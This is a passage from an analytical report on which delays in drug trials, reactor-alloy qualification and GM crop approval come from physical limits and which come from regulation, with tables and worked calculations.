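| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The difference in the last row may be due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to treat milder cases. A trial of a few hundred patients would probably have missed the overall benefit of 2.8 percentage points. Speed and size were therefore both important, and the team could have both only by asking very little of each hospital. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, compare its methods with conventional ones:

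| Feature | Conventional trial | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Long, complex form | Three-page information leaflet |
| Staff training | Extensive | 20 minutes, self-directed |
| Entry criteria | Laboratory results and many exclusions | Criteria the treating doctor can easily judge |
| Data from hospitals | Long, detailed forms | One page at entry and one at the end |
| Follow-up | Detailed collection, with experts judging outcomes | National health records supplement the short forms |

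The RECOVERY trial's protocol was 22 pages long at first. Even after it grew to 33, it was less than a tenth as long as the protocol for an American government trial of the antiviral remdesivir, according to BioPharma Dive. Landray (2020) attributes the trial's speed partly to quick national approval, which every hospital accepted. The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial* (2020) reported that the chief medical officers wrote to every hospital trust urging it to take part.

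Some of these simplifications depended on what the trial was studying. Doctors and patients knew who was taking dexamethasone, which could bias a measure such as pain but hardly affects a count of deaths. Doctors also knew the drug's side effects, and most hospitals already stocked it. The team needed no phase 1 trial, no new factory and no licence to sell a new drug, so its 99 days are not comparable with the ten years a new drug takes.

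The team still spent 81 days recruiting patients, whereas each patient needed at most 28 days of observation. It announced the result before the last recruits had reached day 28, but its July paper had complete outcomes for 99.9% of patients.

### How far 2020 is a fair test

Infections were so common that the vaccine trial needed only weeks to record enough cases. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* lists "overwhelmingly high global incidence" among the reasons for the record speed. By 21 November, the trial had recorded 196 cases among about 28,000 participants over a typical counting period of six or seven weeks. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about a year to reach its target of 151 cases with the same money, rules and staff.

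The eleven-month count also leaves out decades of research. Before 2020, scientists had worked out how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and they applied the same change to the new virus within a day of seeing its sequence. Companies had already tested mRNA vaccines for influenza and Zika in people, according to *Development of mRNA Vaccines*. *SARS-CoV-2–Specific Vaccine Candidates* credits three decades of progress in vaccine science. For a disease that nobody understands, a company could have Warp Speed's budget and still have no vaccine candidate to test in phase 1.

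Some of the time saved on Covid-19 was lost elsewhere. Landray notes that Britain redeployed its national system of research nurses to Covid-19 studies, which left fewer for other trials. GAO reports that most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, so some of the new production displaced other products. Neither estimates the delay to other work. In 2022 IQVIA recorded unusually long gaps between drug trials, which suggests the delay could have been large, although lockdowns and overcrowded hospitals also disrupted research.

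The Swedish heart trial TASTE better shows what simplification can do without an emergency. It tested whether sucking out a blood clot before opening a blocked artery saved the lives of heart attack patients. As Buccheri and colleagues describe, doctors randomised patients through a national registry they already used, and researchers took deaths from the population register. The trial enrolled 7,244 patients in less than three years, while the median trial in Welsh and colleagues' sample took 26 months to enrol 467. TASTE still recruited far more slowly than RECOVERY, which enrolled 11,303 patients in under three months, because heart attacks don't come in waves as Covid-19 cases did.

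### Lessons for slow and rare diseases

Changes to approvals and paperwork should help with almost any disease, because short forms and a single national approval don't depend on high infection rates. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* reports that British regulators cut approval times for Covid-19 trials from months, and sometimes years, to days. Routine health records can make it cheap to follow patients with a chronic disease for many years, but they don't shorten the follow-up.

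The priority given to Covid-19 vaccines is harder to extend to other products. Reviewing every new drug in 18 days would require many more reviewers, and the government could prioritize vaccine supplies only by delaying other orders.

Overlapping phases is riskier when a disease progresses slowly. A company that starts phase 3 of an osteoporosis drug before the phase 2 results arrive might save most of the time between the two phases, but it could spend a year or more paying for a large trial of a drug that doesn't work. It would still need the 24-month bone scan at the end. The FDA's argument for two months of safety data also doesn't extend from a couple of injections to a drug for a chronic disease, because patients may take the drug every day for years and some harms build up slowly.

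Very fast enrolment is impossible for a rare disease. The median phase 3 trial in neuroendocrine tumours, described earlier, enrolled five patients a month. At that rate, enrolling enough patients for a comparison as large as RECOVERY's test of dexamethasone would take 107 years. Researchers studying such a disease can simplify the forms and recruit at every suitable hospital, but they can expect an answer within a few years only if the drug's effect is large enough to detect in a small trial.

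## First trials in people under different rules

A company can give the same new drug to the same number of volunteers in Boston, Melbourne or Shanghai. The volunteers' bodies will process it at about the same speed in each city, so a large difference in how soon the trial starts must come mostly from rules, money or organisation. Comparing countries avoids the main weakness of the Covid-19 evidence, which is that the emergency changed many other things at the same time. But countries differ in more than their rules, and good measurements are scarce.

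### The American route to a first dose

American companies spend most of the wait before a first trial in people preparing their investigational new drug application (IND) to the FDA. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), the required animal safety studies typically take 12 to 18 months. At the same time, the company works out how to make the drug, tests its purity and measures how well it keeps, which the industry calls chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC).

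A company can also ask the FDA for a meeting about its plans, and may wait up to 60 days for one, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department (HHS). HHS puts the average time from requesting this meeting to filing the IND at 380 days but gives no source.

The 30-day review that follows is a small part of the total. If the FDA raises no objection in that time, its part is over, but the company still needs an ethics board's approval and a contract with each hospital. IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) estimates that these two steps add about six months. IFP says ethics boards typically wait until the FDA has finished, while HHS says some do. The boards don't have to wait, and *IND and CTA Submission Principles and Timelines* (2026), a guide from the contract research company Altasciences, notes that a sponsor can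 apply to both at the same time.

Habit also lengthens the preparation. HHS reports that some companies submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps, although FDA guidance calls only for enough to cover the planned trial. Companies told IFP that FDA reviewers typically want several months of data regardless of the guidance. If volunteers will take the drug for four weeks, most of the storage time comes from what a reviewer expects, or what a company guesses a reviewer will expect, even though it looks like a natural delay.

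Companies test too much partly because they fear a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops a trial from going ahead. The Reagan-Udall Foundation cites a study of cell and gene therapies in which holds over manufacturing data took six months to resolve on average. A company that spends three extra months on tests to avoid such a hold saves time on average only if the tests cut the risk of a hold by more than 50 percentage points, which is unlikely. A small company may still run the tests, because a hold can frighten away its investors.

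### Australia's notification scheme

Under the Australian scheme, most sponsors of early trials only notify the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which acknowledges the notice within 5 to 10 working days without evaluating the trial. An ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics together, which takes 6 to 8 weeks at private sites and 8 to 12 weeks at public hospitals, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation.

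IFP also reports that in Australia, sponsors can meet the committee as often as weekly and settle problems as they arise, and that all hospitals use a common contract. Australia exempts phase 1 trials from the manufacturing code that applies to commercial drugs, and the notification form has no separate manufacturing section. IFP estimates that the lighter manufacturing requirements save 6 to 9 months.

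Changing a trial that has already started is also simpler in Australia, where the sponsor usually needs only the ethics committee's agreement. In the United States, the sponsor must file an amendment with the FDA and get approval from the ethics board at every site. IFP cites a Tufts University estimate that an average of 260 days pass between noticing that a trial needs a change and receiving the last approval.

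Some products still need the TGA's permission. *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape*, a guide from the law firm Mallesons, says prior review is more likely for products or trial plans that are more novel or uncertain. It is compulsory for Class 4 biologicals, the highest-risk class of cell and tissue products. Altasciences says a full Australian review takes 30 to 60 days, with pauses if the regulator asks for more information.

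### Whether Australia is really twice as fast

Teslo's estimate that Australian sites can start dosing about twice as fast came from informal interviews. The other available figures start the clock at different points:

| Interval | Country | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug candidate to first dose | United States | 26.5 months |
| Choosing a drug candidate to first dose | Australia | 19 months |
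| Activating a trial at an academic centre | United States | 8.1 months (median) |
| Activating a trial at an independent site | United States | 4.4 months (median) |
| Final trial plan to start of trial | Australia | Under 70 days |
| Start-up at a private site, once the documents are ready | Australia | At least 3 months |
| Lead hospital's ethics approval to first participant | China | 67 days (average) |

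The first two rows are IFP's estimates, which rest on interviews and what little public information exists. By these estimates, Australia is 7.5 months faster, or about 1.4 times as fast. The figures are rough, and IFP elsewhere gives 18 to 24 months for the American preparations. The time it estimates Australia saves on manufacturing could also account for the whole gap, although IFP attributes several months to faster ethics review and site start-up as well.

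The figure of under 70 days comes from HHS, which cites a white paper by Novotech, a contract research company that runs trials in the region. The paper's file name suggests it dates from 2016. The *Guidebook for Clinical Trials in Australia* (2024), from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, gives a more conservative estimate of three months. Precision for Medicine's *Expediting Clinical Trial Study Start-Up in Australia*, a company blog, quotes an executive at the drug maker BeiGene who puts the wait for a first patient at about three months in Australia and six to nine in the United States or Europe.

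If trial start-up takes three months in Australia, it takes about 1.5 times as long at an independent American site and 2.7 times as long at an academic one. "Twice as fast" therefore fairly describes the months just before the first dose, but it exaggerates Australia's advantage over the whole path from choosing a drug to that dose, because animal tests take time in both countries.

American academic centres and independent sites work under the same FDA rules, yet the gap between them is 3.7 months, which is larger than the gap between an independent American site and JETRO's Australian minimum. Academic centres may run more complicated trials, but their contracts and internal approvals probably cause some of the delay. A change in federal law would leave much of that delay in place.

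The Reagan-Udall Foundation describes a research network that replaced each institution's separate ethics review with a single shared review. The time for initial review fell from 66.7 days to 24, but the total time rose from 111.2 days to 123.3 because the institutions also kept their own oversight.

### Other reasons to go to Australia

Companies may choose Australia to save money, even if a trial could start just as soon in the United States. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that phase 1 trials cost about 28% less in Australia than in the United States, and that companies can claim a cash refund of 43.5% of eligible research spending. A trial that would cost about $2.8 million in the United States would therefore cost $2 million in Australia, and a small company could pay as little as $1.13 million after the refund.

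Companies with simple drugs may favour faster countries, and the TGA's slower route for some products strengthens that tendency. IFP sees no evidence of a difference in safety across more than 18,000 Australian trials, but that total includes later phases as well as first trials in people.

Some of the time saved before phase 1 may also be lost later. Australia has too few patients for many large trials, so a company often has to run its later phases elsewhere. If it moves to the United States, it will need an IND and much of the manufacturing data it had put off. It can keep the full saving of 6 to 9 months if it prepares these during a nine-month phase 1 trial. If it waits for the results, it will lose much of that saving but avoid paying for the work if the drug fails.

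### China's two routes

China's formal review of a new drug takes longer than the FDA's. The standard limit is 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. In 2025 the regulator introduced a limit of 30 working days for eligible innovative drugs, which is still about six weeks. However, companies can seek ethics approval during the review. The regulator also increased its number of reviewers from 200 in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024, so part of China's improvement came from adding capacity.

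China's other route, the investigator-initiated trial, bypasses the drug regulator at first. Doctors at a hospital can test an unapproved product once their ethics committee approves the trial and they make a simple filing with the health authorities. The Reagan-Udall Foundation estimates that going from concept to first patient takes roughly six months by this route. Developers use it mostly for cell and gene therapies.

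These trials do not replace the formal ones, since a company that wants to sell the product must still pass a full review of its animal and manufacturing data. But it can include results from the first patients in its application for that review. If the treatment plainly fails, the company can abandon it before paying for the rest of the preparation. The drug regulator sees little of what happens in the meantime, and HHS notes weaker oversight and quality control. The first dose also requires less proof, so paperwork alone does not account for the difference between the six months and the American 26.5.

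### A gene-editing treatment for one infant

In February 2025, about six months after a baby known as KJ was diagnosed with severe CPS1 deficiency, doctors in Philadelphia gave him a gene-editing treatment they had designed for him alone. The condition, which he was born with, leaves the liver unable to clear ammonia, a poisonous waste product of protein. KJ spent his first months in hospital on a very restrictive diet, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *World's First Patient Treated with Personalized CRISPR Gene Editing Therapy*.

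The treatment used a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny fat particles carried instructions into the patient's liver cells for making the editor.

| Step | What the team did | What having a single patient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Found the genetic errors behind his illness | Nothing |
| Design | Tested possible editors in cells with his mutation | The team had only one mutation to correct |
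| Animal tests | Tested the treatment in mice and its safety in monkeys | No long-term studies before the first dose |
| Manufacture | Made a small batch for immediate use | No commercial process or long storage tests |
| FDA review | Received permission in about a week | The agency used its procedure for a single patient |
| Dosing | Began with a low dose, then gave more in March and April | No recruitment, control group or contracts with other hospitals |

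The whole project took at most half the 12 to 18 months that animal safety studies alone usually take, even though its timeline is counted from an earlier point than IFP's, which begins only when a company has chosen a drug candidate. KJ's doctors still tested the treatment in animals and went through the regulator. They saved time by asking a narrower question, whether this treatment was a reasonable risk for a child who might otherwise die. A company testing a drug in healthy volunteers couldn't justify the same risk.

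Money and earlier research mattered too. According to NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease is first to successfully receive personalized gene therapy treatment*, four companies contributed to the study in kind. Base editors and the particles that carry them already existed, and two of the project's leaders had worked on customised treatments since 2023. A hospital starting without that experience would need much longer than six months.

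The team reported encouraging results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2025, but these could establish much less than an ordinary trial. After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medication, and he had no serious side effects. Doctors considered a liver biopsy too risky, so they could not directly measure how many cells the treatment had corrected. They will need years of observation to learn how long the benefit lasts.

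IFP reports that the scientists who made the treatment see its manufacturing requirements as an obstacle to helping many more children this way. A company can spread the cost of a factory process over thousands of customers, but the cost of a treatment for one child can't be shared.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 could save

In November 2025, FDA leaders proposed a way around this problem called the plausible mechanism pathway. If bespoke treatments of the same kind succeeded in several patients in a row, the agency could approve the underlying product even though each patient had a different mutation. In June 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on how developers of cell and gene therapies can reuse earlier findings instead of repeating studies. The second child might then need little more than a new guide molecule and tests of its accuracy. The time saved can't be meaningfully expressed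 as a share of ten years, because nobody could run an ordinary drug programme for a mutation that only one child has.

Other reforms affect ordinary drugs. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which aim to cut the final review to one or two months for selected products. In the same year Britain set a target of cutting the time it takes to prepare a trial from about 250 days to no more than 150 by March 2026. Denmark introduced a 14-day review for early trials run only there. A full European review takes 60 to 106 days, and up to 156 for gene therapies, according to Altasciences.

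The most that each change could save is easy to work out if the wait it removes lies entirely on the critical path:

| Change | Largest saving | Compared with a ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| China: review in 30 working days instead of 60 | 1.4 months | 1% |
| Denmark: 14 days instead of 106 | 3 months | 3% |
| Britain: set-up in 150 days instead of 250 | 3.3 months per trial | 3% |
| United States: ethics review and contracts finished by the time the FDA decides | 6 months | 5% |
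| United States: final review in 1 month instead of 10 | 9 months | 8% |
| United States: less data before the first trial | 12 months | 10% |
| United States: one main trial instead of two in a row | 22 months | 18% |

The last row is the sum of the 16.3 months that IQVIA gives for enrolment and the 24 weeks of follow-up in a typical pivotal trial. Companies that would have run both trials at once save money but no time. A voucher also saves less time for a drug that already qualifies for a six-month priority review.

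Saving time before the first dose makes the ten years start earlier but doesn't shorten them, because that count begins with phase 1. A company also can't expect to get all of these savings. Subtracting 12 months for data and 6 months for ethics review and contracts from IFP's American timeline would leave 8.5 months to the first dose, less than half the time Australia takes. The 12-month figure is the top of the FDA's projection, which Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) advises treating as a policy objective until there are results.

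A company that finishes its manufacturing work sooner may still have to wait for its animal studies. It would save the full amount of time only if the FDA also accepted shorter animal studies or other kinds of evidence.

The FDA's Expedited IND Pilot should provide better evidence about the months around the application. Wicks (2026) reports in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that participating companies will get advice from outside experts and the FDA while they prepare. The agency has said it intends to "stay true" to its early advice, which might persuade companies to submit less. IFP warns that the outside experts could become another layer of review, particularly if they encourage companies to submit everything the FDA might want.

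HHS is far more optimistic about the wider reforms. It estimates that they could halve the time it takes to conduct clinical trials in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). In a ten-year programme, trials and the gaps between them take about 110 months, excluding the final review. Halving that would save 55 months, more than the 49 months that enrolment takes in the rough account given earlier.

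## A high-temperature alloy: years of testing and approval by a standards body

Before engineers can build part of a nuclear reactor from a new metal, they need evidence that it will survive years of heat and pressure, and a committee must accept that evidence. Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, went through this process for a planned generation of reactors that would run much hotter than today's. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which lists the materials designers may use and how much stress each can bear. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020) reports that getting Alloy 617 into the nuclear part of the code took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million.

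A manufacturer had developed the alloy long before for jet engines, and the code already allowed it in ordinary pressure vessels. The 12 years therefore went almost entirely to proving that it was suitable for a new use.

### From first draft to endorsement

Most of the dates below come from Jill Wright's *Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Case* (2015), Richard Wright's *Updated Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Case* (2018) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of ASME Code, Section III, Division 5, High Temperature Reactors* (2023).

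| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1980s | American, German and Japanese reactor programmes test the alloy |
| 1992 | Researchers submit a first draft for nuclear use, which they later withdraw |
| 2005 | A US reactor programme begins new tests |
| August 2015 | Idaho National Laboratory publishes a new draft for high temperatures |
| Late 2016 | ASME approves the alloy for nuclear parts up to 425°C |
| Fiscal year 2017 | Committees start voting on the high-temperature draft |
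| Autumn 2019 | ASME approves the alloy for use up to 950°C |
| January 2022 | The US nuclear regulator's staff finish their technical review |
| February 2023 | The regulator endorses both approvals |

The 12-year figure leaves out the earliest of the new tests and the regulator's review. Counting both, the work took about 18 years.

The first draft failed partly because too little was known about welds, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Creep and Creep-Fatigue of Alloy 617 Weldments*. Thirteen years then passed before the new tests began. The laboratory's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Intermediate Heat Exchanger Materials Research and Development Plan* (2008) still gave top priority to creep-fatigue, the combined damage from steady load and repeated strain, in the alloy and its welds. Some creep-fatigue tests are fairly short. In those that Jill Wright describes, researchers stretched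 a hot specimen, held it for up to 9,000 seconds and repeated the cycle until it failed. A thousand cycles with the longest hold take about three and a half months, so most of the thirteen-year gap can't have been a natural delay.

### Creep, and why the tests last for years

Creep is the slow deformation of a material under steady load. In metals it starts to matter at about half the melting temperature, measured from absolute zero. Today's commercial reactors run at around 290°C, where creep is negligible in most alloys, but the proposed designs would run at least twice as hot.

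To measure creep, researchers hang a constant load on a heated specimen and record how it stretches. The stretching usually slows at first, then continues at a steady rate, and finally speeds up until the specimen breaks. Engineers call this last stage tertiary creep.

ASME approved Alloy 617 for 100,000 hours (11.4 years) of service at high temperature. The project took slightly longer than that. Because power plants run for decades, 100,000 hours is about the shortest life worth qualifying. The most direct way to prove that the alloy lasts that long would be to load specimens for 100,000 hours and see which ones broke.

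More equipment would shorten only part of the work. In 2020 Idaho National Laboratory had 21 creep frames, the machines that hold the specimens. If each frame holds one specimen, 63 tests of 10,000 hours would take three rounds, or 3.4 years. With 63 frames, they would take 1.1 years. The difference is a capacity-limited delay. More frames would not shorten a single 33,000-hour test, which takes 3.8 years.

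### Turning nine weeks into eleven years

Researchers can get an earlier answer by testing at a higher temperature, because heat speeds up the movement of atoms that lets a metal creep. The usual way to convert a short hot test into a longer life at a lower temperature is the Larson-Miller relation:

P = T(C + log t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Larson-Miller parameter, which depends only on the stress | The unknown |
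| T | Temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) | 1,223 for 950°C |
| C | A constant fitted to tests of the alloy | 17.39 |
| t | Time until the specimen breaks, in hours | 1,500 |
| log t | Logarithm of t to base 10 | 3.18 |

The relation follows from t = A × e^(Q/RT), a standard formula for processes that heat speeds up. Here Q is the energy barrier that atoms must overcome, R is the gas constant and A is another constant. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives T(log t − log A) = 0.434Q/R. If Q depends only on the stress, the right-hand side is P, and C is −log A.

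Suppose a specimen breaks after 1,500 hours (about nine weeks) at 950°C. Then P is 1,223 × (17.39 + 3.18), or roughly 25,150. At 850°C, T is 1,123, so log t is 25,150 ÷ 1,123 − 17.39, or about 5, which gives a predicted life of about 100,000 hours.

The value of C comes from Jill Wright's analysis of 296 specimens. Her fitted curve puts the stress in this example at about 29 megapascals, equivalent to hanging 3 kilograms from every square millimetre of metal. Her draft gives a minimum rupture stress of 22 megapascals for the same temperature and life, to allow for weaker batches. Further safety rules reduce the stress a designer could use to 12 megapascals.

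The prediction is sensitive to C. *Review of Code Cases Permitting Use of Nickel-Based Alloy 617* (Brust, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022), the nuclear regulator's technical review, describes values of about 15 to 20 as typical. The nine-week test would predict a life at 850°C of 62,000 hours with a C of 15 and 174,000 hours with a C of 20. Researchers need long tests at several temperatures to determine the right value.

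### When the hot test gives the wrong answer

The Larson-Miller relation assumes that the same process damages the metal at the test temperature and at the lower service temperature. If a different process causes the damage in service, the hot test can't detect it.

Alloy 617 has such a mechanism. Between roughly 500 and 780°C, tiny particles form inside the metal's crystal grains and make the grains stronger than the boundaries between them. As stresses left over from welding or bending relax, the strain concentrates at those boundaries, and the part can crack. Brust and colleagues report that such failures, known as stress relaxation cracking, typically occur after one or two years of service. The Larson-Miller relation, which has no term for a badly treated weld, predicts a life of more than 30,000 years at 700°C for the load in the example.

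The code now requires three hours of heat treatment at 980°C for parts that will work in the dangerous range. The regulator's reviewers thought this might not be enough and recommended that reactor designers also plan joints and welding methods to prevent cracking.

Predictions had failed before with other metals. Jill Wright recounts that pressurised stainless steel tubes leaked sooner than expected from tests on simple stretched specimens. In those steels, tertiary creep comes with the growth of small internal holes, so ASME began limiting stress to well below the level at which tertiary creep starts. The same rule sets most of the long-term stress limits for Alloy 617. But this alloy often goes through a long tertiary stage with no measurable holes, so the rule may well be stricter than necessary.

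The tests also took place in air. In some published experiments, the alloy broke sooner in helium, the gas that would surround it in some reactors. The code leaves each designer to address the effects of gas, corrosion and radiation separately.

### How a limit on extrapolation sets the wait

ASME therefore limits how far researchers may extrapolate in time. Idaho National Laboratory puts the limit at a factor of three, and Richard Wright puts it at three to five. ASME's code accepts a factor of ten for ordinary pressure vessels.

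| Standard | Longest test needed for a life of 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 11.4 years |
| Nuclear, factor of three | 3.8 years |
| Nuclear, factor of five | 2.3 years |
| Ordinary pressure vessels, factor of ten | 1.1 years |

The metal creeps at the same rate in every row. ASME chooses the factor, much as a drug regulator chooses whether to accept a surrogate endpoint, and physics then determines the wait. The stricter nuclear limit adds 1.1 to 2.7 years, which gives engineers more time to discover slow forms of damage before the metal goes into a reactor.

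Testing at higher temperatures doesn't remove the limit. ASME's guidance calls for data at intervals of about 50°C, with tests long enough to keep extrapolation within a factor of five. Brust and colleagues counted 348 rupture tests from 29 batches of Alloy 617. The longest had run for about 40,000 hours, so the final extrapolation was only by a factor of 2.5.

*Alloy 709 Code Qualification Status* (Sham, 2021) describes a newer project's staged schedule for qualifying a stainless steel. The plan is to start all the creep tests together and apply for approval of longer service lives as the data arrive.

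| Service life | Years of testing before an application |
|---|---|
| 100,000 hours (11 years) | About 4 |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 7 |
| 500,000 hours (57 years) | 12 |

Designers can begin work after four years, while the longer tests continue off the critical path. The schedule depends on having enough equipment and money. It was still on track when Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summary of FY 2024 A709 Code Case testing* came out, and the main tests for the first application were due to finish by the end of 2024. Sham adds that computer simulations of the damage, checked against experiments, could justify a larger extrapolation factor.

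### Committees and the regulator

The votes on Alloy 617 took three years. Richard Wright says its supporters split the draft into sections for specialists to consider. The section on permitted stresses went first to a working group and then to a subgroup on high-temperature design. After that it needed approval from four more subgroups and the materials committee, and the whole draft still had to pass the main nuclear committee. The members are volunteers who meet four times a year. They hadn't added a high-temperature nuclear material since the 1990s, and Idaho National Laboratory says reviving the process was itself a challenge.

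The approval for temperatures up to 425°C roughly shows how long committees take when creep is hardly an issue. Most of its figures came from existing code tables or short tests. Members were already voting on it in August 2015, but approval took more than another year, until late 2016.

Voting improved the high-temperature draft. Reviewers found that someone had swapped the permitted stresses for 1 hour and 10 hours at certain temperatures. But the version ASME published still contained a mistake in a strain equation, which a working group noticed afterwards.

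The regulator took another three years and four months to endorse the result. It had begun reviewing the code's high-temperature rules in 2019, but ASME approved Alloy 617 too late for that review to include it. Staff later recalculated the long-term stress limits using several methods. Their limits differed from ASME's by up to 13%, which they considered acceptable given the other safety margins. They also looked for independent creep data but found too little for a meaningful check. Meanwhile, the regulator's concerns about notches, where stress concentrates, led to more experiments, described in Idaho National Laboratory's *Effects of Notches on the Intermediate Creep-Rupture Life of Alloy 617 Weldment*.

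Endorsement wasn't strictly necessary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents the code as one acceptable way to show that a part is safe, so a company could have argued its own case sooner. But it would have had to defend years of creep data alone, and few companies would want to go first.

### Nuclear fuel and battery cells

With nuclear fuel, researchers can speed up the exposure itself. Fuel changes as its atoms split, so a sample that runs at four times the power per unit of volume accumulates the same number of splits in a quarter of the time. A full-sized pellet would overheat, but a thinner one loses heat more easily. The temperature difference between the centre and surface of a long cylinder is:

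ΔT = qR² ÷ 4k

Here q is the heat produced per unit of volume, R is the radius and k measures how well the fuel conducts heat. Halving the radius allows four times the power with the same temperature difference, so a year in a test reactor can substitute for four years of ordinary use. Oak Ridge and Idaho national laboratories have both developed tests that use small fuel samples in this way.

The shortcut works for damage that depends on the number of atoms split. But gas that seeps slowly out of the fuel has only a quarter of the usual time to escape, and the metal tube around the fuel has less time to corrode. A small sample also may not press against its tube as a full-sized pellet would. Developers still need to test complete fuel rods and may have to wait for space in one of the few suitable reactors.

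Battery makers face a similar problem with cells for electric cars. A cell that takes three hours to charge and three to discharge needs 6,000 hours, or about eight months, to complete 1,000 cycles. Faster charging shortens the test but can deposit metallic lithium inside the cell, damage that slower charging might never cause. Cells also age while idle. If the reactions that age them double in speed with every 10°C rise, a common rule of thumb, two years of storage at 45°C age a cell as much as eight years at 25°C.

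Much of this ageing may not delay the car. Carmakers typically approve cells in stages, from hand-built prototypes to samples from the finished production line, and the ageing tests can run during this process. If approval takes three years and the ageing test two, the test has a year of slack. A late change to the cell's chemistry can use up that slack, because the supplier may have to start the ageing test again.

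### Do new materials take 10 to 20 years?

People who write about materials often say that a new one takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market. A common source is the White House's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), which gives that range for the time from initial research to first use. The document launched a federal programme to halve the delay, so the White House had a reason to stress how long it was.

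Its best-known example is the lithium-ion battery, which took about 20 years to get from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. The delay would be about 15 years if measured to first use instead, since Sony began selling the batteries in 1991.

How long Alloy 617 took to develop depends on which dates are used. The new tests and approvals took 18 years, which is within the range, but 31 years passed between the first nuclear draft and the regulator's endorsement. If first use is the standard, the alloy arrived decades earlier, in jet engines. The claim is reasonable as a rough guide to demanding uses such as aircraft and reactors, but it does not show how much of the delay nature imposes.

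### AI and robots in the materials laboratory

AI has mostly sped up the search for materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 380,000 stable crystals. The same year, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed the A-Lab's result, arguing that the automated analysis was unreliable and that none of the compounds was new.

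Later projects aimed more directly at useful properties. In 2025 an MIT team reported that it had used CRESt, a system that combines AI models with laboratory robots, to explore more than 900 chemical mixtures in three months. The team found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This was a gain in discovery, but the team wasn't trying to qualify the catalyst for years of service.

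None of these projects shortened a qualification. If AI cut the search for an alloy from three years to three months, a 33,000-hour creep test would still take 3.8 years. AI could save more time by helping researchers extrapolate further. Argonne National Laboratory's *Updated ASME design correlations and qualification plan* explores machine learning as a supplement to the usual formulas for qualifying 3D-printed 316H stainless steel for reactors. The original plan, *ASME Code Qualification Plan for LPBF 316 SS*, treated the printed metal as completely new, even though conventional 316 steel is already in the code.

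The printed steel needs its own tests. In creep-fatigue tests at 595°C with an hour's hold in each cycle, printed samples failed in fewer than 200 cycles, according to *Microstructure-Based Understanding of High-Temperature Deformation Behaviors in Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (2025). A model trained only on conventional steel could miss such failures if the printed version behaves differently. Even an accurate model would save no creep-testing time until ASME accepted shorter tests based on its predictions.

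### Nature's share: a low and a high estimate

The low estimate uses the looser nuclear limit, a factor of five, and assumes that every creep test starts on the first day. The longest test then takes 2.3 years, which is 13% of the 18 years from the first new tests to the regulator's endorsement. Even this share may be too high, because researchers already had some creep data from the 1980s.

In the high estimate, nature accounts for 38% of the laboratory's 12-year project, which is the full 40,000 hours (4.6 years) of the longest rupture tests. That is probably too high, since a factor of three would have required only 33,000 hours.

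Both estimates apply to a service life of 100,000 hours. A part meant to last 500,000 hours needs 11.4 years of creep testing, even if the results are extrapolated by a factor of five. If the votes and the regulator's endorsement then took as long as they did for Alloy 617, the whole process would take almost 18 years, and the delay imposed by nature would account for 64% of it.

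## A genetically modified crop: growing seasons and approvals

Most field crops give one harvest a year, so a breeder who misses the planting season must wait for the next one. Developers of genetically modified (GM) crops face these seasonal waits as well as a long approval process. They insert a gene, often from another species, that gives the plant a trait such as resistance to insects or tolerance of a weedkiller. They then breed the trait into varieties that farmers want to grow, and seek permission in the countries where people will grow or eat the crop.

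### What the industry surveys measured

The most quoted figures come from two surveys of large seed companies. In the first, which the consultancy Phillips McDougall ran in 2011, a new trait took an average of 13.1 years from the start of discovery to launch, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). Regulation was the longest phase, taking 36.7% of that time. By the second, from the consultancy AgbioInvestor, the average had risen to 16.5 years and regulation's share to 51.1%, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022).

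Multiplying these numbers does not reliably show how long regulation took. The trade group BIO (2023) and its allies used this method in a letter to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), concluding that regulation took 8.4 of the 16.5 years and putting the earlier figure at 4.8 years. But in 2011 the companies reported 5.5 years for registration alone, which is 42% of 13.1 years.

The 2022 percentage refers to the sum of all the stages, many of which run at the same time, and the 2011 one probably does too. Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, reproduce the 2022 figures:

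| Stage | What the company does | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Looks for genes that might give the trait | 25.5 |
| Late discovery | Narrows down the candidates | 27.7 |
| Construct optimisation | Refines the piece of DNA to insert | 28.6 |
| Event production and selection | Inserts the DNA into many plants and picks the best result | 35.3 |
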